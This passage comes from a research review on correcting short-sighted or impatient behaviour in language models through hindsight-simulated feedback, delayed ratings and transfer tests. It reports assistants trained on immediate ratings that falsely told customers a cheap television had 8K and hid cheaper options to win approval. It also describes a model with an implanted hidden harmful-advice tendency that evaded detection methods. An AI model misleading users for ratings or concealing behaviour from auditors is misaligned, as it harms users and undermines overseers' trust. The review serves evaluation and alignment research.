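Developers could also ask the same person to rate a conversation twice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that requests one rating after a conversation with a chatbot and another when it detects a related event. Someone who asked for travel advice might get the second request after a booking confirmation arrives. In a two-week trial, eight participants had 182 recorded conversations, 71 of which received a follow-up. Trust ratings changed, mostly downwards. Participants attributed the changes to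 having checked the advice or reviewed their options, not to the passage of time alone.

The trial was small and exploratory. Participants rated six qualities, so a single result just under the usual significance threshold ($p = 0.045$) could be chance. If the drop in trust is real, it suggests that the first ratings came too early, but it is little evidence about $\beta$, because the participants had learned something between ratings.

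The later rating isn't automatically right either. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that reinforcement learning relies on stable rewards, while human preferences drift over time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accordingly don't treat either rating as correct. If a developer wanted to compare the two ratings to measure how much weight raters misplace because of timing, they would have to give raters the same information both times, so that the only difference was how far away the consequences were. For most advice, that would mean finding out or predicting the consequences before the first rating.

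## Collecting feedback after outcomes are known or simulated

A rater who doesn't know that interest builds up during a payment holiday can better judge advice to take one after seeing the debt a year later. The developer can wait a year or show her a model's prediction of the debt. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the second option, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their experiments cover shopping and similar advice but include no choices between sooner and later outcomes, so they are indirect evidence about temporal bias.

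### From advice to rating

In one of their test cases, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, and only the shop's assistant can see the product details. Television A costs 1860 dollars and C costs 1438, and both have 8K. B costs 1010, but its listing doesn't give the resolution. The method has four steps:

1. The assistant gives advice. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K.
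2. A simulated customer, played by another language model, decides. It chose B.
3. A world model, which predicts the consequences of a decision, generates the outcome. It might report that the picture on B is not 8K.
4. An evaluator judges the service after seeing both the conversation and the outcome.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step, so the evaluator judges the assistant while still believing its claim. Each judgement in the training data compares two shops, and the developer trains the assistant on these comparisons with standard methods. In the same test, the assistant trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

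### Why hindsight is harder to inflate

After the conversation, the user has a belief $b$ about the state of the world $s$, such as which televisions have 8K. The foresight value of the conversation is the utility $U$ she expects given that belief. The hindsight value is the utility expected under the world model's belief, $w$:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}\,[U(s)]$$

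Suppose buying B is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. An honest answer might leave the customer thinking there is a 30% chance it does, which gives an expected utility of −0.4. A false assurance could raise her estimate to 95% and the expected utility to 0.9. If the world model doesn't see the conversation and puts the chance at 10%, the hindsight value of buying B is −0.8 whatever the assistant says.

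Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation removes the assistant's incentive to mislead the user about outcomes even if the world model is inaccurate, because the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant says. But the assistant still influences what the user buys, so it can learn to exploit those errors. If the world model wrongly predicted that cheap televisions last for ten years, training would reward the assistant for recommending them.

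Liang and colleagues also prove that longer simulations bring the ratings closer to the true value of the advice. They define utility as a sum of rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step into the future. If the simulation covers $N$ steps, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step. The error shrinks quickly for an impatient user and slowly for a patient one. If value falls by half each year, the years beyond a ten-year simulation carry about 0.05% of the total weight. At a discount rate of 5% a year, they carry 58%. This is a worst case in which the effects of advice never end, and a customer can check a television's resolution on the first day. For advice about pensions, however, a short simulation would itself make the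 ratings short-sighted, because everything after the last step counts for nothing.

The proof assumes that evaluators discount exponentially and make only random errors. It therefore doesn't cover a rater with present bias.

### Results with simulated customers

Besides the shop, Liang and colleagues built a restaurant guide and an adviser on online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each case offers three options, each with a price and eight features. Two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the assistant. The larger Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the world model and the evaluator. For each setting, they generated 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,200 separate test cases.

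They trained the assistants with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes new answers and a reward model scores them. In most experiments the evaluator had "partial hindsight", meaning it learned about the chosen item but not the others.

Their utility measure gives 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if she buys an item without the feature she needs. If the item has that feature, the score is the lowest price of any such item divided by the price she paid. A customer who pays 500 dollars when the cheapest suitable item costs 400 scores 0.8. The table gives averages for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

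| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight, Llama-3.1-70B as world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight, Llama-3.1-70B as world model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO on immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, since their average utility was −0.71. Hindsight feedback brought satisfaction and utility much closer together. It worked nearly as well when the small assistant's own model predicted the outcomes, but predicting whether a television has 8K is much easier than predicting whether someone will keep to a budget.

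The improved assistants were still not very good. The best result in the table was an average of 0.18, while customers who always left without buying would average 0. A perfect assistant would average less than 1, since some cases had no suitable item, but probably still well above 0.18.

Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in restaurant and course advice. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility substantially.

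An evaluator with only partial hindsight can miss bad advice. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant told her that only A was suitable, so she bought it and scored 770/950, or 0.81. An evaluator who learns only that A has adjustable racks has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight could still encourage an assistant to hide prices. Showing the evaluator all the options would fix this in a shop with three dishwashers, but for a life decision it would mean simulating every alternative.

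### The human study

Because one model played the customer, world model and evaluator, the simulated results could reflect its blind spots. Liang and colleagues checked it against people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 participants for each. The model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. If the model's true rate of agreement with the majority were 80%, it would still match them in all ten about one time in nine.

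In a separate experiment, 200 people each went through one shopping case with an assistant based on Llama-3-8B. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. They rated the service from 1 to 5 and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the item.

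| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. This is good evidence that people reward confident false claims and that hindsight training makes an assistant less likely to produce them.

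The study provides no evidence about waiting, since half of the participants finished the whole session in under five minutes. Participants were also shopping for an assigned requirement without spending their own money. Their second rating differed from the first because they had learned a fact, so the study covers raters who lack information, but not those who know the consequences and give them too little weight.

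### Transfer to tests of truthfulness

Liang and colleagues then gave the shopping assistants three standard tests unrelated to shopping. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. HaluEval tests whether a model can detect invented facts in an answer, and TrustLLM covers invented facts, sycophancy and privacy. On TruthfulQA, hindsight training improved accuracy, while training on immediate feedback lowered it. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on the other two tests.

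| Test | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering (accuracy) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue (accuracy) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries (accuracy) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, invented facts (average accuracy) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, answers that shift with the user's preference (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
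| TrustLLM, refusals to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Hindsight training did better than immediate feedback in every row, so its effect extended well beyond the shopping task. Some of this advantage arose because immediate feedback made the model worse. On HaluEval's question answering, the hindsight model scored only one point above the original, and random guessing would score 0.50. The reduction in sycophancy was also small. Liang and colleagues report these scores without margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

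Only honesty about facts seems to have transferred. An assistant could become more honest and still prefer 100 dollars today to 110 in ten days, and none of the tests would detect that preference.

### Applying hindsight to choices over time

A developer could try to correct impatience by simulating the outcomes of intertemporal choices, but the result would depend heavily on when the outcomes are rated. Suppose one simulated user takes 100 dollars today and another waits ten days for 110. On day five, an evaluator would see that the first user has 100 dollars and the second has nothing, but on day ten the second has 10 dollars more.

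Rating at the later date would favour waiting for any premium, however small. If the choice is between 100 dollars today and 101 in ten years, an evaluator at the end of the ten years compares the two amounts and prefers 101. A model trained on such comparisons would always wait. To avoid this, the simulator has to track what the user who took the 100 dollars did with it. At 5% interest, it would have grown to about 163 dollars. If she spent it on an urgent repair, the evaluator should count the damage she avoided.

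Looking back can also reverse present bias instead of removing it. In the loan example from the previous section, the payment holiday was worth 3 at first and 2 later, and the budget was worth 1 and then 5. Someone who rates them a year later counts the later effects in full but may give the earlier ones only half their weight. She would then score the holiday 3.5 and the budget 5.5, which is the right order. But she would score a harsher plan, worth −4 at first and 3 later, at +1 when its total value is −1, because she counts only half the initial hardship. A model trained on such ratings could learn to recommend sacrifices that aren't worth making. These numbers are invented, and the shopping experiments could not reveal such an effect, since the customers went through no hardship and learned the outcome within minutes.

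Luck can also distort the feedback. Suppose insurance costs 100 dollars and covers a 1% risk of losing 20,000 dollars. The expected loss without it is 200 dollars, so the insurance is worth buying. If the world model generates one outcome for each choice, the uninsured person comes out ahead in 99 of 100 comparisons. An evaluator who picks the better outcome each time would teach the model to advise against insurance. Scoring the size of each gain or loss and averaging over many simulations would avoid this. In the shop, chance played little part because an item either had the feature or didn't.

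Hindsight simulation can correct predictions that the assistant has influenced, and Liang and colleagues show this for factual claims about products. They did not measure the assistants' discount rates before or after training, and their definition of utility takes the discount factor as given. It is unknown whether the method would make a model's own choices more patient or more consistent.

### Waiting for real outcomes

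Feedback based on real outcomes avoids the errors of a world model. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' trial of repeated ratings, one participant told coworkers what ChatGPT had said about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. A world model with the same outdated information as ChatGPT would not have revealed the error.

Most of the recorded conversations were about homework, and the second rating came 44 hours after the first on average. That delay is long enough to find out whether an answer was accurate, but much too short to judge a loan or a change of career. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also point out that they can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was predictable. Unlike Liang and colleagues, they didn't train models on the ratings they collected, so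 the trial doesn't show whether delayed ratings would improve a model.

Some evidence suggests that immediate and later effects diverge in real use. *Who's in Charge?* found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that might undermine their ability to decide for themselves, although this could also reflect a genuine wish to defer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a relationship-seeking AI improved users' mood in the moment more than a relationship-avoiding one. The benefit faded over repeated sessions, and long-term well-being did not improve.

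Such findings are hard to turn into training data. A real user who takes the payment holiday never learns how the budget would have worked out for her, so delayed feedback gives only one outcome, while training on comparisons requires two. The developer could randomly give similar users different answers and compare the groups. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used this kind of design with 1,400 adults, who had a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or none. Those with an AI completed 12 conversations over three weeks. But this design measures the effect of an assistant's overall style, while training a reward model requires scores for individual answers.

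Denton, Davani and colleagues describe the same attribution problem in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026). Users' lives change for many reasons while they are talking to a chatbot, so a good or bad year is weak evidence about the effect of any one reply. They add that long studies are hard to scale and usually produce results after developers have finished the model.

Many participants also drop out before the second rating. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them, or 37%, about a year later. At that rate, a developer would need to recruit about 27,000 people to get 10,000 follow-up ratings. The missing ratings could also bias the result, since users who followed bad advice might be less willing to return. Researchers can adjust for this statistically, as that study did, but the adjustment relies on assumptions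 about who leaves.

The choice of follow-up date can change the findings. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), one group of participants stopped using AI for a time. They did not differ significantly from the control group in how competent and autonomous they felt when the period ended, but they did two weeks later. A single rating at the end of the period would have missed those effects, and developers can't easily know in advance how long to wait before collecting feedback.

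### Longer conversations and long-term measures

Multi-turn reinforcement learning is an easier way to lengthen the horizon. It rewards an answer for how the rest of the conversation goes, so it could discourage a reply that pleases the user at once but confuses her three messages later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note, however, that this horizon generally covers only the conversation or a simulated continuation of it. Interest on a loan, for example, builds up after the conversation ends, so a multi-turn reward would not reflect it unless the simulation included the user's later decisions.

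In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose that developers build preference datasets that follow users over longer periods. They also propose using signs of long-term harm, such as a loss of skills, as feedback in training. The paper is a research agenda, and they trained no models for it. They warn that these signs can mislead, because a user may have a problem without mentioning it in the chat.

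A long-term measure can also be the wrong one. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, first optimised for clicks, and many later switched to longer-term measures. Denton and colleagues report that these were mostly retention and continued engagement, which can accompany addiction. A chatbot developer who replaced thumbs-up clicks with the share of users still active after a year could repeat that mistake. The feedback would arrive later but would still measure how appealing the product is. A user who keeps coming back about her debts may be returning because the earlier advice failed.

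### Checking simulations against real follow-ups

Since real feedback is slow and simulated feedback may be wrong, a developer could use a small amount of real feedback to test the simulation. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) does something similar for conversations. A language model plays a user from a written description, a judge compares its behaviour with the real user's, and another step rewrites the description to reduce the differences. For hindsight ratings, the developer could simulate the outcome of each piece of advice, predict the rating the user will give two days later, and compare it with the real one.

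Large or systematic gaps would show where the world model or the simulated rater needs improvement. For example, if simulated users kept to their budgets far more often than real ones, training would reward the budget advice too much. Good agreement after two days would be weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate for a loan that runs for years. Mitchell and colleagues report that most current simulators cover only a few sessions and that their scenarios become less realistic as the period grows, so the developer would also need some follow-ups at the longer delays.

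## Testing whether a correction carries over to other tasks

Hindsight training in a simulated shop made assistants somewhat more truthful on unrelated tests, but nobody checked whether it also made them more patient. Testing of the other techniques has a similar gap. A developer who trains a model to prefer 110 dollars in ten days to 100 today mainly wants sound advice about pensions and repairs, and agents that do some work now to save more work later. A correction transfers if it persists on tasks unlike those used to make or test it, and some tests of transfer are much more demanding than others.

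### Five degrees of transfer

The easiest test to pass uses new amounts in the same format. If a model trained on offers of around 100 dollars also chooses well between 3,700 and 4,150, it has not just memorised its training questions. *Sparks of Rationality* has a suitable set of questions that combines many pairs of amounts with many pairs of delays. Most models showed no orderly discounting on these questions, so a correction may have to make their choices orderly before anyone can measure their discount rate.

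Rewording the offer and reordering the options shows whether the model responds to the offer itself or only to a familiar phrase. Writing hundreds of paraphrases by hand is slow, but *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* automates most of the work. The researchers wrote pairs of templates with gaps, and GPT-4o filled the gaps to fit one of 200 management scenarios, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to continue a drug trial. Gaps that appear in both templates get the same text, so the two versions differ only in the feature being tested. A test for preference reversals would vary only the starting date. The researchers checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result.

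Non-monetary goods such as food, health and effort are even less similar to the original task. Many have no market rate to determine the right answer, but a tester can still compare a choice about today with the same choice about next week. Choices about costs are especially revealing. Asked whether to pay a bill of 100 dollars today or 110 in ten days, a patient person pays today. A model that has merely learned to answer "later" will put the bill off, making the same mistake as present-biased people.

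Open-ended advice prompts list no options, so the model has to identify the trade-off itself. Scoring the answers is harder because a judge may reward words like "resilience" and "long-term". It is safer to record what the model recommends in cases with a fairly clear answer. For example, someone with spare cash and credit card debt at 20% interest should pay the debt before booking a holiday, and someone with a leaking roof should repair it before adding to their pension.

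The most demanding test is a multi-step task in which the model itself must do extra work now to save work later. Suppose an agent has a limited number of tool calls (requests to other programs) and must answer questions about a folder of documents. Building an index takes six calls and saves one call on each question. With 20 questions, the index saves 14 calls overall, but with four questions it uses two more calls than it saves. If a correction makes the agent build the index for 20 questions and not for four, it has changed the agent's actions as well as its recommendations.

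A correction can carry over to some tasks more strongly than to others. For example, Mráz and Shenk's time vector changed choices about money a great deal but travel plans only moderately.

### The deadline test

A single score can mislead, as shown by the investment questions that Rios-Sialer and colleagues put to 30 models. Each of the 960 prompts offered 20,000 dollars in six months or a larger sum in ten years. The prompts combined three sizes of the larger sum, eight framings, two label styles, both option orders and ten deadline conditions, including one with no deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues define coherence as how often a model picks the smaller payment when the deadline is one, two or five years away and the larger payment would come too late. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

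| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

The first column shows the 4B model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely. At the deadlines where its figure is 47 to 53%, it almost always took whichever option came first rather than wavering between the two, so swapping the order changed its answer in at least 94% of pairs. Qwen3-4B, a related model run here without its reasoning mode, had a coherence of only 24%. It chose the ten-year payment steadily more often as the deadline lengthened. This smooth rise doesn't show a fine sense of time, because a sensible chooser would never pick that payment for a deadline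 under ten years and would switch abruptly once it could arrive in time.

Several frontier models reached 95 to 100% coherence, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models did so by using a shortcut, taking the early payment whenever the deadline was under ten years. The evidence is that the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came to depend on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both payments arrive in time and the larger one is a very good deal.

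The case for a shortcut is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, which gave the same answer in both orders 98% of the time at those long deadlines. Because the larger payment always came after exactly ten years, the supposed shortcut also gives the same answers as correct reasoning at deadlines between six months and ten years. Changing the payment date would distinguish a model that uses the shortcut from one that compares the dates. If the deadline were five years away and the larger payment were due in three, a model following the ten-year rule would take the smaller sum even though both payments would arrive in time.

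A high coherence score is also easy to get by accident. A correction that made a model always take the early payment would raise its coherence to 100%, and the problem would show up only at the longer deadlines. Most models were also more coherent when the prompt described a committee or stressed trade-offs than when it described a personal choice, so a tester who used only the committee version could overestimate how well a model would advise an individual.

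### False signs of success

Position bias can make a model look patient. Without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment every time the prompt listed it second, but only 23% of the time when the prompt listed it first. A tester who always listed the early payment first would think the model was completely patient. The average over both orders, 62%, hides this difference, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report how often a model makes the same choice in both orders. If it makes the same choice in 92% of pairs, changing the order can move the overall share of patient choices by at most eight percentage points.

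Models may also recognise textbook questions, so a correction could teach a model only to give the approved answers to those questions. To check for this, a tester can keep the numbers and change the setting. For example, the Kirby choice between 31 dollars today and 85 in a week could become a choice between 31 hours of a contractor's time now and 85 hours a week later. If the correction works on the original but fails on the new version, the model has probably learned only how to answer the original question.

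Asking small Qwen3 models to reason aloud changed their discount rates, so a correction trained on single-letter answers might disappear when the model reasons before answering. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* uses one prompt that lets the model reason freely and another that extracts its choice from the response. This is closer to normal use, but it does not guarantee that the choice follows from the reasoning. A tester should run both the forced-answer and free-reasoning formats and read some of the responses.

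### Stated preferences and conduct

A correction that reliably changes a model's answers may not change its behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted about 94% of new ones. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund one of the outcomes it had ranked.

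Judges who didn't know what the sponsor had promised to fund preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could write better. The sponsor's promise also had some effect, since the models wrote worse when it was to fund something harmful. None of the outcomes concerned time, and writing quality is only one kind of behavior. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that says it would wait for 110 dollars will also put in effort now for a later benefit.

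*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found a similar gap for social preferences. It compared 15 sets of one-off choices with three games of one to five rounds, in which two players earned money and affected an environment. Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 valued the other player's money about as much as their own in the one-off choices, but gave it almost no weight in the games. Parameters fitted in one game helped predict choices in the others, so another game may be a better guide to an agent's behavior than a set of one-off choices.

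Instructions also carried over unevenly between tasks. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on it averaged 0.98 in a game about preventing a collective loss but 0.42 in one about a shared resource. An instruction to value the future might carry over just as unevenly.

A poor choice in a multi-step task need not come from impatience, because the agent may have failed to look ahead. Abels and colleagues separate the two possibilities in their model of behaviour. When the agent does look ahead, it values an action $a$ in state $s$ as

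$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta U + \delta\,V(s')\big]$$

where $\Delta U$ is the immediate change in utility, $\delta$ is the discount factor, and $V(s')$ is the value of playing on from the next state. With probability $\omega$, it considers only $\Delta U$ and ignores everything after it.

Suppose an action loses 4 points now and gains 6 in the next round. Leaving random errors aside, an agent with a $\delta$ of 0.5 values it at −1 and never takes it. An agent with a $\delta$ of 1 values it at 2 when it looks ahead, but if $\omega$ is 0.4, it fails to look ahead 40% of the time and passes up the action. Training on choices between smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards might help the first agent, but the second is already perfectly patient and needs to look ahead more reliably.

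Behaviour can also drift over a long task. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eleven models repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a common fund. In the first round, eight models' contributions fell within a preset margin of human behaviour, but by the last round none did. People typically contribute less as such games go on, but seven of the models contributed more. Although this game tests cooperation, a test of patience that stopped after one choice could miss the same kind of drift.

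At least one large study tests waiting itself. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose minute by minute between eating a marshmallow for one point and waiting until the end for two. The agent ate early in about 24% of 19,200 runs, and in about half of those it ate at the first decision. Agents that could see what others were doing ate early more often than isolated ones.

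The experiment also tested a plausible correction. Some agents had to question themselves before every decision, while others could choose whether to do so. Compulsory questioning raised the odds of eating in any given minute by 42%, although the researchers had expected it to help. An instruction to reflect might therefore improve answers on a questionnaire but worsen decisions in a longer task.

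But much of the impatience came from the roles in the prompt. The researchers told many agents that they were children or craved sweets. When they removed both age and craving, nearly all agents waited to the end, which left little impatience to correct. The marshmallow test is also famous, so the model may have already learned which choice counts as self-control.

### Effects beyond the target

Narrow training can change more than the developer intended. It changed the market prices of Lu and colleagues' agents, and some of Africa and Mani's models had picked up broad misbehaviour from narrow harmful training. Neither study trained models on choices about time, so it is unknown how far the effects of such training would spread. It could usefully make a model more careful about maintenance and savings, but it could also make the model advise someone with chest pain to wait, or change its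 attitude to gambles.

A behaviour can also go unnoticed because it appears in only one context. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, gave a version of Qwen3-8B a tendency to recommend harmful quick fixes in only one kind of situation. Ten standard methods for drawing out hidden behaviour did not distinguish this model from a control model. But when they briefly fine-tuned a small fraction of each model's weights on openly short-sighted answers, the model with the hidden tendency learned to give such answers faster than the control.

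A correction could similarly leave impatience behind in contexts that nobody thought to test. A developer might check for this by training both the corrected model and a reliably patient one on a few impatient answers, then comparing how quickly each becomes impatient. This use of Kane and colleagues' method is untested, and they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### How far each technique has been tested

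The table shows the most demanding kind of test reported for each technique in the studies described so far. Prompting, steering and fine-tuning have two rows each because different versions reached different degrees.

| Technique | Furthest degree tested | What the test concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting: future-oriented instruction | None beyond a fixed list of money choices | Time preference | Large shift in two of twelve models |
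| Prompting: compulsory self-questioning | Multi-step task | Time preference | Agents gave in more often |
| Steering with a time vector | Open-ended advice | Time preference | Advice shifted in both directions |
| Steering in a job search | Multi-step task | Time preference | Weaker than in one-off money games |
| Fine-tuning on non-myopic answers | Open-ended answers | Time preference | Somewhat less myopic |
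| Fine-tuning on one game | Multi-step market | Selfish and moral preferences | Prices changed, but with few runs |
| Consistency training | Open-ended answers | Race and gender bias | Bias grew more slowly |
| Reward-model correction | None of the five | Answer length | Weaker preference for long answers |
| Hindsight feedback | Open-ended advice | Honesty about products | Fewer regretted purchases |

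The two prompting rows show why the furthest test of a technique can be misleading. Nobody gave the marshmallow agents the future-oriented instruction, and the self-questioning they were given made them do worse. None of these studies tested a single correction at all five degrees. None of the table's tests of time preference checked whether preferences reversed when the same pair of rewards was moved from the present into the future.

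### A minimal test battery

A developer could cover the main risks with five parts:

1. Choices in formats absent from training, including costs and non-monetary goods. Each appears in both option orders, with and without room to reason.
2. Choices where "sooner" is right, because the premium is too small, the payer is unreliable, or the need is urgent. Some should have deadlines, with payment dates that vary so that a fixed cut-off fails.
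3. Shifted pairs, which repeat an offer with both dates moved further away and nothing else changed.
4. An agent task such as the document index, with both many and few questions. The agent should first estimate the total cost of each plan, so that the tester can distinguish a miscalculation from impatience.
5. A general check of knowledge and planning, along with some gambles and harmful requests, to catch side effects.

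The developer should run all five parts on the original model, the corrected model and a model with a dummy correction. Including the dummy helps check that the content of the correction makes the difference. It could be a neutral sentence for prompting, a random vector for steering, or shuffled labels for fine-tuning.

The parts also need separate scores. A model that always waits gets 100% on the shifted pairs and 50% on choices where "sooner" is right half the time. Averaging the two scores gives 75%, which looks respectable and would hide the 50%.

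A battery with more questions can detect smaller effects. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points with 100 independent questions and about five with 400. Twenty paraphrases of one offer give less information than 20 different offers, because the model may make the same mistake on all the paraphrases. The developer should repeat the battery after any later training.
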